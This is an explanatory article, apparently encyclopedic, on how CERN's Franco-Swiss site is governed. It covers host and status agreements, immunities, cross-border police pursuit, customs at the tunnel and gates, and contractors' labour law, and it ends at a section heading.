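# CERN's Franco-Swiss site and international organizations with several host states

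## What a host state is and what several hosts complicate

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty. It is legally separate from those states and can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. It has no territory, so its offices and laboratories have to be located in a state, which is called its host state. The organization and the host state conclude a treaty, called a host agreement, that sets how far the host's laws apply to the organization's premises and affairs and how much authority the host's courts, police and tax offices have over them. A host agreement is also called a headquarters agreement, seat agreement or status agreement.

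Many organizations have one host state, but CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, has two, because its laboratory lies across the border between Switzerland and France near Geneva. CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, machines that bring beams of subatomic particles close to the speed of light and make them collide so that physicists can study the results. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from military work, requires it to publish its results and places its seat in Geneva. Twelve states signed the treaty. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, including the newest, Slovenia, which joined in 2025. At the end of that year, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first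 financial year 2025* (2026), the organization paid staff equal to 2,575 full-time posts, along with 1,235 fellows and graduates. It also had 12,639 users, visiting scientists who work with its machines but are employed by universities or institutes elsewhere. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is an underground ring 27 kilometres round. The Wiener Zeitung's *Treffen sich zwei Nadeln in der Luft*, a newspaper report from the tunnel, describes how it runs beneath both the canton of Geneva and the adjoining part of France.

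### Why an organization needs a host agreement

Without a special agreement, an international organization has much the same legal status in its host state as a local company. The tax office can tax the money that other members pay in, a court can freeze its bank account over a disputed invoice, police with a warrant can seize its files, and the ministry that issues residence permits can create difficulties for a foreign director it dislikes. The other members could object to such actions even if the host state had no malicious intent.

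An ordinary French or Swiss tax on CERN would fall mostly on the other 23 member states. According to CERN's table of contributions for 2026, France pays 13.0% and Switzerland 3.8% of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, and the other members pay the remaining 83%. Each member has one vote in the Council, the governing body of state delegates, so the two hosts hold two of the 25 votes.

Gröniger-Voss (2007), in slides on CERN's legal status, described the aim as an organization that can function without interference by individual member states. The founders pursued the same aim in the Convention, which bars the Director-General, who runs the laboratory, and the staff from taking instructions from any government. The member states also undertake not to influence them. This undertaking protects staff better when the government giving it cannot prosecute them for doing their jobs.

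The Convention leaves the details to separate treaties. CERN is to agree with each member on whatever privileges and immunities the two consider necessary for its work. If the member hosts one of CERN's laboratories, the agreement must also regulate the "special relations" between them, which in practice means matters such as land, radiation and fire. CERN's Legal Service lists nine resulting documents. Four are a status agreement and a lease with Switzerland alone, and the same pair with France alone. The Swiss status agreement dates from 1955 and the French one from 1965, when CERN extended its site across the border. France and Switzerland concluded two more with each other, and all three parties signed the remaining three, on radiation safety, contractors and emergencies. With a single host, CERN would probably have needed a status agreement, a lease and perhaps something on safety, and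 most of the other documents exist because of the border.

### What privileges and immunities cover

Privileges and immunities are exemptions from a state's taxes, courts and officials that an organization and its staff receive so that they can do their work. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), which the member states drew up as CERN's activities spread into all their territories, is a good guide to what these exemptions usually include. In France and Switzerland, the host agreements prevail where they conflict with the protocol.

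No police officer or other public agent may enter CERN's premises without the Director-General's consent, though officials may treat consent as given in a fire or similar disaster when there is no time to ask. CERN may not shelter anyone the authorities want for a crime. Nobody can sue CERN over its official activities or seize its property unless the Council waives the immunity or one of a few exceptions applies, such as a claim for damage after an accident with a CERN vehicle. CERN pays no direct taxes and no duties on what it imports for its work, but it does pay charges that are only the price of a service.

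Under the Protocol, only the Director-General has the privileges of a diplomat. Other staff have considerably fewer. No court can try them for what they said or did as part of their duties, even after they leave CERN. Outside their duties, they must answer to the local courts like other residents, for example if they hit a cyclist on the way home or stop paying rent. They pay CERN an internal tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and they are exempt from national social security provided CERN gives them equivalent cover.

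An immunity of this kind stops a court or an official from acting, but it does not make a wrongful act lawful. The personal immunities serve the organization's work and the independence of its people, and whoever can waive one must do so if it would impede justice and the work does not depend on it. In place of the courts, CERN must also offer arbitration for most of its contracts and an international tribunal, normally that of the International Labour Organization, for disputes with its staff. CERN can write its own rules where national rules do not apply. Gröniger-Voss gave its labour and safety rules as examples, and added that national safety procedures do not apply directly, although CERN respects the hosts' standards in practice.

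Under the widest exception, every state that is party to the Protocol keeps the right to take precautionary measures in the interest of its security. The state should approach CERN first, where it can, and agree with it on how to protect CERN's interests. The Protocol does not define security, so a determined government has considerable room to use the exception.

The personal immunities do not cover contractors, the outside firms that provide services such as cleaning or maintenance on the site. The Protocol reserves staff privileges for "officials", meaning members of CERN's own personnel, and a contractor's employees are not among them. A cleaner employed by an outside firm therefore pays ordinary income tax and social security contributions, and relies on ordinary national law for her wages and hours. If the organization has two host states rather than one, someone must also decide which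 state's law applies.

### Territoriality and where it fails

Territoriality usually determines which state's law applies: the law of the state where an act takes place governs it. Similarly, a state's police and inspectors may act on its own territory, but on another state's territory only with that state's consent. For an office in one city, these two rules settle almost every question about whose law applies and whose officials may act. If a contractor's employee falls on the stairs, there is one labour code, one accident insurance scheme and one inspectorate, which still needs the organization's permission to enter. The host agreement makes exceptions to a single legal system, so it is clear which state's law applies where there is no exception.

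A crew that maintains pumps at CERN for an outside firm might start the day in a hall in Switzerland and finish it in one in France. Under strict territoriality, the crew's minimum wage, maximum hours, public holidays and labour inspector would change at the border, possibly several times in a shift. The firm would have to keep two sets of records for one job, and firms bidding for the contract could reasonably disagree about which country's labour costs to include in the price. CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors' personnel*, which announced an October 2010 agreement with both hosts on this problem, acknowledges that the site, a "fine symbol" of collaboration, also causes legal and administrative difficulties. The parties agreed on the predominant-share rule, which applies the labour rules of the country where they expect most of the work to be done.

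That rule works because a contract can have its centre of gravity in one country, whereas smoke from a tunnel fire can cross the border. France, Switzerland and CERN dealt with emergencies in a separate treaty, published by the United Nations as the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* and CERN (2016). It treats the fenced site on both sides of the border, and everything underground, as one area. CERN can call in the emergency services of either host or both. They may also come on their own initiative when a serious accident endangers people or the security of the host states. CERN normally commands the operation. A host can take over command if it considers its own security in danger, but if the danger extends to both hosts, they must agree on who commands. An organization with one host would not need that last provision, which is the weak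 point of CERN's scheme because it requires two governments to agree during an emergency.

People also cross the border. An engineer may live in a French village, have an office in the Swiss part of the site and spend her afternoons in an experimental hall in France. Tax and social security authorities generally need to know where a person lives and works, and she works in both countries. CERN's internal tax and insurance remove most of this difficulty for its own staff, but not for contractors' employees. The difficulty can return for staff when they retire, because the Protocol does not oblige states to exempt CERN pensions from income tax.

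### One site, several sites, or a sector on foreign soil

An organization or facility can involve several states because a border crosses its site or because it has sites in different countries. The European Space Agency has its headquarters in Paris and large technical centres in other countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. Each centre lies wholly inside one state, so territoriality determines which state's law applies there. Complications arise between centres because agreements that the agency negotiated with different governments at different times may treat colleagues of the same rank differently, and because an engineer who transfers to a centre in another country changes host state.

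EuroAirport Basel-Mulhouse-Freiburg is another kind of case. The whole airport is in France, a few kilometres from the Swiss city of Basel, but by treaty France allows Swiss officials to work in one sector of it and apply Swiss rules there on matters such as customs. French law still applies in that sector for other purposes.

These layouts call for different treaties. A body with separate sites can sign a two-party agreement with each host, and the hosts need little contact with each other. CERN's hosts have to agree with each other as well as with CERN. EuroAirport depends on the agreement between France and Switzerland, because a Swiss officer would have no authority there without French consent.

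### Five questions

The arrangements differ mainly in how they settle five questions. An AI developer with data centres in several countries would face versions of the same five, and would also have to consider whether spreading its sites would reduce any one state's leverage over it.

1. Whose law applies? The law of the place is the default. The parties can keep it, extend one state's law to a whole site, or use a test such as where most of the work falls. For its own staff an organization may have internal rules that displace national law.

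2. Who may enter and arrest? With one host the issue is whether the organization consents. With two it is also whether an officer from one host may go into the part that lies in the other, and what powers the officer has there.

3. Who inspects safety? Two national authorities may have different limits and procedures for the same equipment. They can divide it at the border, inspect jointly, or leave the matter to the organization's own rules under some form of supervision.

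4. What do staff owe in tax and social security? The salary is usually the easy part. Pensions, family members and the host's own nationals are harder. The Protocol, for example, lets a state refuse its nationals duty-free import of their furniture, though it has to exempt their CERN salaries from income tax like anyone else's.

5. What happens if one host withdraws? Leaving the organization and taking back the land are separate acts, and a treaty may regulate one without the other.

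CERN's Convention has few withdrawal rules specific to host states. Any member may leave by written notice, subject to any minimum period it has committed to a programme. The departure takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a notice given in October 2026 would normally end a membership on 31 December 2027. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 (Spain returned in 1983), but neither hosted any part of the laboratory. If CERN dissolves, the state where it has its seat must carry out the liquidation. To enter into force, the Convention needed seven ratifications, including that of Switzerland, the seat state.

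A departing host's options for the site depend on the host agreements and leases, and largely on the equipment. The European Space Agency could lose one centre and keep working at the others, with some disruption. The Large Hadron Collider needs its full ring, so losing the arc under either country would stop it.

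## How CERN extended from Geneva into France

The Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss governments each proposed a site for the laboratory, and the provisional council that preceded CERN chose Geneva in 1952. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to the city's central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organizations already there. In June 1953 the canton's voters approved the choice by 16,539 votes to 7,332. Construction began in 1954 on 40 hectares at Meyrin, on the French border, according to Senator Taittinger's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972).

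Switzerland and CERN signed their status agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), on 11 June 1955. It makes CERN a legal person in Switzerland and gives it the usual privileges and immunities there, including the inviolability of its land and buildings. Either party can take a dispute over the agreement to a tribunal of three if talks fail to settle it. The canton of Geneva gave CERN land in a separate contract, dated 11 February 1959 according to the *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* (1973) between France and Switzerland.

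### The storage rings and the three acts of 1965

CERN's next large project was the Intersecting Storage Rings, two rings in which protons from its existing accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, would circulate in opposite directions and collide. The synchrotron accelerated protons to an energy of 28 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Senator Monteil (1966), in another *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, wrote that the rings would be equivalent to a conventional accelerator of 1,700 GeV. The rings had to be near the synchrotron, which would supply their protons, and the Meyrin site already reached the border. Monteil wrote that, for technical reasons, the new installations could only be built on French territory.

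At the opening of the Intersecting Storage Rings, François de Rose, a French ambassador who had sat on CERN's Council, recalled the plan to produce protons in Switzerland and collide them in France. He said that de Gaulle's government and the Swiss authorities had welcomed the idea from the start, although it might have seemed extravagant. His speech is one of those collected in *Inauguration of the Intersecting Storage Rings* (1971), by Jentschke, Johnsen and colleagues.

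The parties signed three acts on 13 September 1965. A caption on Google Arts & Culture gives their order: the lease of the French land to CERN, then the convention between France and Switzerland, then the agreement on CERN's legal status in France.

The lease gave CERN 40 hectares next to the Meyrin site for a symbolic rent, doubling CERN's area. France granted the lease as a landowner, and under the bill that Monteil presented, Parliament would approve only the other two acts.

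The status agreement gave CERN roughly the same legal status on the French land as the 1955 agreement had given it on the Swiss land. A lease could not easily have done this, because CERN's privileges and immunities bind courts, police and tax offices as well as the landlord.

France and Switzerland needed the third agreement because neither could decide in an agreement with CERN what the other's authorities would do. Nor could CERN decide this, since it cannot authorize a Swiss officer to act in France. The *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965) makes territoriality the general rule, with exceptions mainly for urgent police work.

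Switzerland and CERN also exchanged letters on the same day, in which CERN agreed, among other things, to insure itself against liability and to fence the Swiss part of the site except where it bordered the French land. On the French side, CERN put up a 2.6-kilometre fence, which, according to Google Arts & Culture, was meant to make the new land inaccessible from France. People therefore normally reached the land through Switzerland, although it was under French law.

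The member states authorized construction from 1 January 1966, but the Swiss parliament did not approve the Franco-Swiss convention until December 1967. The convention entered into force on 5 March 1968, so France and Switzerland had no treaty in force on the enlarged site for the first two years of the project.

### The strip where CERN may not build

Article VIII of the Franco-Swiss convention bars CERN from building anything above ground on its site within 10 metres of the border on the French side or 2 metres on the Swiss side. The ban applies along the stretch of border marked in red on a map annexed to the convention.

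CERN can ask both governments for an exception if it considers a building indispensable to its work. The governments consult each other before deciding. To build a shed eight metres inside France, for example, CERN would have to apply to Switzerland too. For a structure that straddles the border, the 1965 letters also require a special agreement in which France takes part.

CERN must also protect the boundary stones and pay for any repairs. If a stone moves or breaks, CERN has to notify both states, which tell it what repairs to make and check them afterwards.

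The convention gives no reason for the strip or for its unequal width. In practice, the strip prevents any building from straddling the border and falling under two labour codes. The open ground also keeps the border visible to customs officers and police. The ban on building applies only above ground, so beam lines and tunnels can cross underneath.

### The contest for the 300 GeV accelerator

While CERN was planning the storage rings, physicists were also asking for a much larger conventional machine, and in 1963 a European committee recommended a 300 GeV proton accelerator. Europhysics News (1970) described the first design as a ring 2.4 kilometres across. That ring would enclose about 450 hectares, more than five times the 80 hectares CERN had after the 1965 lease, so the plan called for a second laboratory elsewhere in Europe.

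In June 1964, the Council invited its members to propose sites. CERN's *Archives of Cornelius Jacobus Zilverschoon (1923-2012)* record an initial list of about a hundred, of which about 22 became official offers. Experts examined these, and in 1966 CERN sent out a further questionnaire on social and administrative conditions. The Council had the results by June 1967 but made no choice. In 1968 it appointed "three wise men" to help it decide. According to CERN's *Site selection* (1968), they were Bannier from the Netherlands, Chavanne from Switzerland and Boggild from Denmark.

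By 1969 five sites were left to visit: Göpfritz in Austria, Le Luc in France, Doberdo in Italy, Drensteinfurt in Germany and Focant in Belgium. None of the three wise men came from these countries. The members still could not agree, and Britain's refusal in 1968 to take part had already hurt the project.

In 1970, John Adams, the project leader, proposed using the Proton Synchrotron as an injector, which accelerates the protons before they enter the larger ring. According to a photo caption by CERN (1972), this made the higher energy cheaper to reach, but the new ring then had to be next to the old one. The Council also no longer had to choose one of the five candidates and disappoint the other four. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with the saving.

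The Council approved the programme on 19 February 1971. Adams reported in *The European 300 GeV Programme* that ten of the twelve member states joined it. The French candidate site, Le Luc, had lost, but nearly all of the machine was still built in France. At the inauguration of the storage rings, de Rose said he hoped the first extension into France had made the second easier. That seems likely, since by then the two governments had a working treaty to extend.

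### Two laboratories and a new French agreement

The original Convention provided for only one laboratory, so adding a second required an amendment that every member state had to accept. According to CERN's revised text, the Council recommended the amendment in December 1967, when the accelerator could still have gone to any of the candidate countries. The amendment entered into force on 17 January 1971, a month before the Council approved the accelerator beside Geneva.

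The amended Convention allows "one or more international laboratories", each with its own Director-General. It also lets members choose which programmes they join, as long as they take part in at least one basic programme, so the 300 GeV programme could go ahead with ten of the twelve states. CERN ran Laboratory I at Meyrin and Laboratory II at Prévessin, in France, as separate administrations until it merged them in 1976. Before the merger, its two Directors-General, Adams and Willibald Jentschke, both signed its agreements with the host states.

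France committed to providing 411 hectares, and CERN asked Switzerland for about 70 more. To assemble the land in time, the French Parliament passed a special law in July 1971, and a decree in December declared the purchase to be in the public interest. Including the earlier 40 hectares on each side of the border, roughly four-fifths of CERN's land would be in France.

The 1965 status agreement did not suit a site like this because it covered only the leased land, a fenced annex with its entrance in Switzerland. CERN and France signed a revised agreement on 16 June 1972. Taittinger gave three reasons for the revision: CERN wanted a legal status that held throughout France, the French and Swiss rules needed to match more closely, and the new site had features of its own.

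The accelerator's depth was the most unusual of these features. It lies about 40 metres underground on average, and parts of it run beneath farmland. The 1972 agreement therefore limits inviolability to buildings, enclosed land and underground installations. A gendarme may walk across an open field above the ring but needs CERN's consent to enter the tunnel. The agreement also lets CERN make internal regulations for its whole site in France.

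The 1972 agreement entered into force on 8 March 1973. It still defined CERN's status in France when Pintat (2015) reported to the Senate on an amendment to it, in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*. The amendment ended a dispute over two buildings in Paris, which CERN's pension fund had bought in 2008 without paying about 1.2 million euros in registration duties. France held that the agreement exempted CERN only from direct taxes. Under a settlement signed in 2013, CERN paid and France compensated it with a contribution. Future purchases are exempt if CERN uses the buildings as official premises, a category that excludes canteens, housing and nurseries.

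CERN and France again used a separate contract for the land, signing a lease for the Prévessin site and an amendment to the 1965 lease on 9 December 1972.

Two exchanges of letters then updated the older treaties. In the *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973*, France and Switzerland extended their 1965 convention to all of CERN's land, old and new, but its police rules still applied only to the Meyrin site. They agreed that a single tunnel would be the passage between the two sites. Any other road on the new land that directly linked the two countries would need their joint approval, but underground scientific installations and technical tunnels would not. In the *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973*, Switzerland and CERN limited inviolability on the Swiss side to premises, enclosed land and underground installations. The French agreement already had the same limit, so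 a tunnel that crosses the border has the same protection in both countries.

### Clauses that tie the hosts together

Several clauses of the 1965 convention, and one in the letters of the same day, limit what either host state can do with its part of CERN without considering the other.

Article I leaves CERN's seat in Geneva but does not guarantee Switzerland that it will stay there. It provides only that the extension into France does not alter the seat clause of the founding Convention. Since 1971, that clause has allowed the Council to move the seat to the site of another CERN laboratory if two-thirds of all member states agree, which means 17 votes with 25 members. The seat also determines the currency of CERN's budget and, more importantly, which state winds up the organization.

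If CERN were dissolved, Switzerland would have to sell or hand over CERN's property, settle its debts and distribute any surplus among the members in proportion to their contributions. Much of that property is on land that France leases to CERN. Article IX therefore obliges Switzerland to make its liquidators respect France's rights, including preferential rights, under the French status agreement and lease with CERN. France gave Switzerland certified copies of both documents so that the liquidators would know these rights. If only one programme ended, the Council would wind it up instead, subject to CERN's agreements with the hosts.

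**Responsibility.** Article IV is based on the position that neither France nor Switzerland is internationally responsible for what CERN or its staff do in the course of their work. On that basis, a third country damaged by an experiment would have to seek redress from CERN, not the hosts. Each host also has this protection in its own agreement with CERN, but Article IV adds a duty on the two governments to combine their efforts when the general interest requires joint intervention. A country outside these treaties is not bound by the disclaimer and could still argue that a host had failed in a duty of its own.

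The French lease provides for CERN to transfer the lease, or its buildings and installations, to a third party. In the 1965 letters, CERN agreed to do so only with the consent of the Swiss government, which may not refuse without an important reason. Switzerland had an interest in this because, at the time, a new occupant of the French land would have had to come and go through the Swiss site. However, the letters do not bind France as the landowner.

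Under Article XIII, the Franco-Swiss convention ends on the same day as CERN's status agreement with either country, whichever ends first. Either party to the Swiss agreement can ask for a revision and, if negotiations fail, end the agreement with two years' notice. The 1965 French agreement, which was revised in 1972, also had a two-year notice period. If Switzerland gave notice in March 2027 after failed talks, for example, both its agreement with CERN and its convention with France would end in March 2029.

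CERN is not a party to the convention, but it could end it by denouncing its agreement with Switzerland. The end of a lease would not by itself end the convention. If the convention ended, CERN would not have to leave either country, and each state's law would still apply on its own side. However, the building strip, the protection of French rights in a liquidation, the arrangements for police and the labour rules added in 2010 would all lapse. CERN and the remaining host would then have to run a cross-border site without any of the rules written for it.

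## Border, customs and police on CERN's site

Articles II and III of the 1965 *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* limit each state's law and officials to its own side of the border inside CERN's site, apart from the exceptions in two annexes. Annex 1 covers police and rescue services. Annex 2 covers contractors and, among other things, lets labour inspectors cross the border.

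No fence runs along the border inside the Meyrin site, so a thief can walk past a boundary stone into the other country. Without an exception, police chasing him would have to stop at the border.

### When police may cross the line

In urgent cases, Annex 1 allows police from the side where an offence was committed to take whatever measures the pursuit and investigation require on the other side. They may arrest the suspect and seize stolen goods or evidence. The annex does not define urgency, but urgent cases would presumably include a suspect heading for a gate and exclude a theft from the previous month.

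When officers make an arrest across the border, their state must immediately inform the state where the arrest took place. The officers must hand over the suspect and anything they have seized to local officers. They also draw up a record in two copies, one for each state. The ordinary rules of extradition and mutual legal assistance then govern sending the suspect and evidence from one country to the other. The local authorities can hold the suspect for 48 hours while the arresting officers' state prepares a request for his provisional arrest.

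An officer who crosses the border works under the law of his own country and may use his weapon only in self-defence. The country he enters must protect him as it would its own officers. If a Swiss officer breaks a detector in the French part during a chase, its owner has to sue in the Swiss courts. The courts judge the case as if the damage had happened in Switzerland, and they may not treat the owner differently because of nationality.

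Even in urgent cases, Article III requires officers who cross the border to respect CERN's rights under its agreements with both states. A gendarme chasing a thief into a building in the Swiss part of the site therefore still needs the Director-General's consent.

The Director-General can also ask either state's police to protect the site or restore order. In urgent cases, these officers have the same powers across the border. Under the letters that Switzerland and CERN exchanged in 1965, a Director-General who calls the French police must tell the Swiss authorities at the same time. Swiss officers may attend if the operation extends into the Swiss part of the site.

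Until 2019, the annex covered only the police. France and Switzerland added rescue and medical services in letters of 2 March and 2 May 2017, which took effect on 31 October 2019. These services may now cross the border on much the same terms as in the 2016 agreement on emergencies. According to the bill before the French Sénat, the letters were meant to settle what legal protection rescue crews would have, which courts would try any offences, and how victims would obtain compensation for damage.

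Switzerland and France's *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* limited the annex to the Meyrin site. So if someone steals equipment at Prévessin and escapes into Switzerland, the French police have to rely on ordinary cooperation between the two countries.

### A theft in the French part

Suppose a Swiss technician steals an oscilloscope from a hall in the French part of the Meyrin site and gets as far as the Swiss part.

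French officers may follow the thief onto the Swiss side of the site and arrest him there, because the theft took place on the French side and he is about to get away. Swiss police may also arrest him, since he is on their territory. Both forces need the Director-General's consent to enter CERN's premises. If the thief is a member of CERN's staff, his immunity does not protect him, because stealing is not part of his duties.

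If the French officers make the arrest, they hand him and the oscilloscope to the Swiss police. Switzerland then holds him. If it is only waiting for a French request, it can hold him for up to 48 hours.

Switzerland also prosecutes him, under Swiss law, although he committed the theft in France. Article 9 of the annex provides that when a national of one host state commits an offence on the other's part of the site, his own state tries him. France would therefore have little reason to request extradition and would mainly need to supply evidence. The annex does not explain how Switzerland opens its own case after the 48-hour detention, but Swiss prosecutors would presumably follow their normal procedure.

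A French technician, however, would have committed the theft in his own country, so France would prosecute him and would have to get Switzerland to hand him over. France would also prosecute a German technician, because Article 9 covers only French and Swiss nationals. For the many people at CERN who are neither, the place of the offence still determines which country prosecutes.

The pursuit rule and Article 9 can assign the arrest and the trial to different states. If the Swiss technician were still in the French part of the site, Swiss police could not cross the border to arrest him for the theft, even though a Swiss court would try him. The annex gives the right of pursuit to the state where the offence took place, so the French police would have to make the arrest.

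The convention gives no reason for Article 9. One likely reason is that neither country normally extradites its own nationals to the other, so a thief who reached the side in his own country might otherwise have been difficult to try. However, the article also applies to someone the police catch on the spot, where this problem does not arise. It has no rule for people with both nationalities, who are not rare around Geneva.

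### Each state's security powers

Article V of the 1965 convention lets the civil or military authorities of each state take any measures they judge necessary for that state's security. They may consult each other and CERN, depending on the circumstances, but they do not have to. CERN's 2004 Protocol is slightly stricter because, under it, a state should approach CERN first where it can.

Article V does not mention crossing the border, and Article III allows officials to cross only for the reasons in the annexes. A French security measure should therefore stop at the border. It could still disrupt work on the Swiss side, for example if France closed an installation that a team there needed for its experiment.

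The two governments must share any information that could affect their decisions under the convention. If they cannot settle a disagreement about its meaning themselves, they must use a 1925 Franco-Swiss treaty on conciliation and arbitration. An arbitrator would probably find it difficult to rule against a security measure, because Article V lets the state taking the measure judge what is necessary.

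### The fence and the ban on using the French entrance

The enlarged site could easily have become an unguarded border crossing. With a gate in each country and no barrier between them, anyone could have driven a van full of goods from France into Switzerland without meeting a customs officer.

Article VI prevented this by banning people and goods from using the entrance on French territory. The ban had two exceptions. French officers could take prisoners and seized property out through that entrance, and under the French lease the Director-General and the French authorities could agree to open it, provided that the Director-General told the Swiss. Article VI still cites article 5 of the annex for the police exception, although the 2017 letters moved that provision to article 6.

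Because of the ban, French officials needed another way to reach the French part. Article VII lets them take the road between Saint-Genis and Meyrin and use the Swiss entrance, in uniform or not. They have to show official papers proving their identity, position and the purpose of their visit. A French tax inspector on official business in the French part could drive into Switzerland and enter CERN from there.

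Swiss customs also needed to watch the outside of the site. In the 1965 letters, CERN agreed to leave a patrol path two metres wide along the outer side of the fence in Switzerland. According to the letters, the fence was partly meant to make customs and police checks easier.

### The tunnel between Meyrin and Prévessin

The single tunnel linking the two sites is in France, at the RN 84 main road, but it connects the two countries without passing through a normal border post.

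Switzerland and CERN set the conditions for using the tunnel in their *Echange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), which is separate from the exchange on inviolability with the same dates. Only CERN's own goods may go through the tunnel. They must first have cleared French or Swiss customs under the formalities for CERN goods, unless they are already in use or in storage on the site. A contractor's goods must go through a customs office, so a welder who finishes a job at Meyrin and needs her firm's equipment at Prévessin has to take it by public road and through customs.

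The tunnel is open only to people who work for CERN and are moving around the site on duty, and to escorted official visitors. Entering the Swiss part of the site this way does not give someone the right to enter the rest of Switzerland. Swiss officers may check for that right at CERN's Swiss gates.

CERN's own guards run the daily controls at the tunnel. CERN gives their names to the Swiss authorities and regularly sends Swiss customs a record of the goods that have passed. In return, Switzerland keeps no permanent staff there, but its officers may make spot checks. CERN must provide them with a control post nearby, which they can reach in uniform through the site. A Franco-Swiss convention of 1960 authorizes these checks and also governs border offices where the two countries carry out their controls side by side. EuroAirport has a similar arrangement covering a much larger area.

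In an emergency, the guards must close the tunnel as soon as the Swiss authorities ask, then wait for Swiss officers to arrive. The Swiss authorities must inform the Director-General at the same time but do not need the Director-General's approval.

CERN's *Information Note on the Rules for Use of the Tunnel* (1998) shows how detailed the rules became. Staff could not use the tunnel to travel to work from outside or to go to the bank, the post office or a restaurant. CERN goods needed a signed transfer slip. Drivers could carry a few personal things without declaring them to customs, such as a pocket calculator, a small musical instrument or records borrowed from the Staff Association's record club. They could not take skis, alcohol, animals or any food beyond a snack.

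The tunnel remains a controlled crossing. In a September 2024 announcement of repairs there, CERN described the gate as "a border crossing" that requires a specific authorization. According to CERN's *Access*, authorized vehicles can pass on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. In 1998, staff could ask the fire service to open the tunnel outside normal hours for an urgent transport, with 20 minutes' notice. A later CERN notice raised this to two hours to give the host states time for any checks.

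### Gate E

Staff who lived in France still had to enter the Meyrin site from Switzerland, which added to the traffic at the border. In 2004, France and Switzerland changed their 1973 letters to allow a new gate, Gate E, near the roundabout at Saint-Genis-Pouilly. CERN says the gate was meant to relieve two nearby customs posts.

At first, the gate was for CERN officials only. In 2006, Switzerland and France extended it to scientific and technical personnel and to contractors' employees. They described the extension as provisional until works at Geneva airport and a tram line to Meyrin were completed. CERN's *Rules for the Use of Gate "E"* (2018) still admit both groups, along with children on their way to CERN's nursery school.

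These rules keep the main purpose of the old ban. People may use Gate E only to travel between France and their work at Meyrin, and may not cross the site to reach the other country without special permission. The Director-General must consult the local French and Swiss authorities before giving this permission. Users may carry only personal effects that need no customs declaration, and CERN's guards may search their vehicles.

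Under the 2018 rules, Gate E was open for entry in the morning and for exit in the late afternoon and evening. CERN has relaxed these hours while it rebuilds Gate B, another entrance to the Meyrin site. From 31 August 2026 to 7 February 2027, personnel and contractors can use Gate E in both directions between 6.30 a.m. and 8 p.m., according to CERN's *Redevelopment of Gate B*.

### Free movement for people, customs for goods

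Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders, but it is outside the European Union's customs union, whose members charge no duties on trade with one another and apply a common tariff to imports from elsewhere. People at CERN can therefore usually cross the Franco-Swiss border without stopping, but goods may still need a declaration.

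On 12 December 2008, Switzerland stopped systematic checks on travellers at its land borders. A visiting scientist who needs a visa for a short stay can now use one Schengen visa for both France and Switzerland, according to CERN's *Travel to and within the Schengen Area*. Members of personnel with a residence card from either host can also visit the other without a visa. They still need to carry identity documents. According to CERN's *Reminder*, police can check anyone travelling within the Schengen area, including at the local borders around Geneva, and a person without the right papers may be refused entry.

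Schengen did not change the customs treatment of goods. According to CERN's *Shipping and Deliveries*, only one service may import or export CERN's goods, and it completes the customs formalities at Meyrin. Staff at Prévessin only receive and deliver goods. Contractors have to make their own arrangements, for example with a customs agent at the Meyrin border post. CERN also warns outside scientists who bring equipment to CLEAR, a test accelerator on the Swiss part of the site, that they may have customs paperwork and fees.

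The customs border also affects where CERN asks suppliers to deliver. If a French firm delivers to Prévessin, the sale takes place in France, so CERN pays value-added tax and claims it back. In its delivery guidelines, CERN says the refund can take more than three months, so it prefers French suppliers to deliver to Meyrin, which avoids the tax. The customs declaration for such a delivery costs 65 Swiss francs, so the guidelines do not require it when the tax would be less than that. At the standard French rate of 20%, this exempts orders below about 325 francs.

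Many of CERN's vehicles have Swiss number plates, and EU customs rules treat a Swiss-registered car or van as a temporary import each time it enters France. Since May 2015, these rules have required a driver who lives in the EU to be able to show an employment contract. According to CERN (2017), the regional French customs office agreed to accept a CERN access card instead, from both CERN personnel and contractors' employees. CERN's own rules still forbid private use of the vehicles, such as for shopping.

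## Which labour law covers contractors at CERN

Until 2014, contractors' employees at CERN came under a different labour law whenever they crossed the border inside the site for work. In 2010, CERN gave the example of a painter who finishes a wall in a restaurant and then crosses the road to paint a door at the Computer Centre, in the other country.

French and Swiss labour law differed considerably. Christian Bataille compared them in his report on the problem to the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2013). In France, overtime normally began after 35 hours a week. In Switzerland, it began when an employee exceeded the hours in the employment contract or a weekly limit of 45 or 50 hours, depending on the job. Employees had at least five weeks of paid leave in France and four in Switzerland. Switzerland had no national minimum wage, but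 collective agreements set minimums in many industries, and pay was generally much higher than in France.

About a hundred firms, with around a thousand employees, worked permanently at CERN under service contracts, according to the impact study attached to a 2012 French government bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord*. For the Swiss part of the site, firms from outside Switzerland had to declare their staff to the Swiss authorities or obtain Geneva work permits. Otherwise CERN could not register the staff, according to its *Assignment of personnel to work in Switzerland*.

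Some firms were tempted not to apply the two labour laws strictly, according to the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012), in which the Swiss government presented the eventual solution to its parliament. Their employees demonstrated and went on strike to make CERN put pressure on the firms, and for many years these protests regularly paralysed CERN's work. Labour inspectors could not easily establish which law applied to a person's work at a given hour. The government of Geneva, which supervises the local labour market, called the system unmanageable and almost impossible to check.

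### From CERN's request to the treaties

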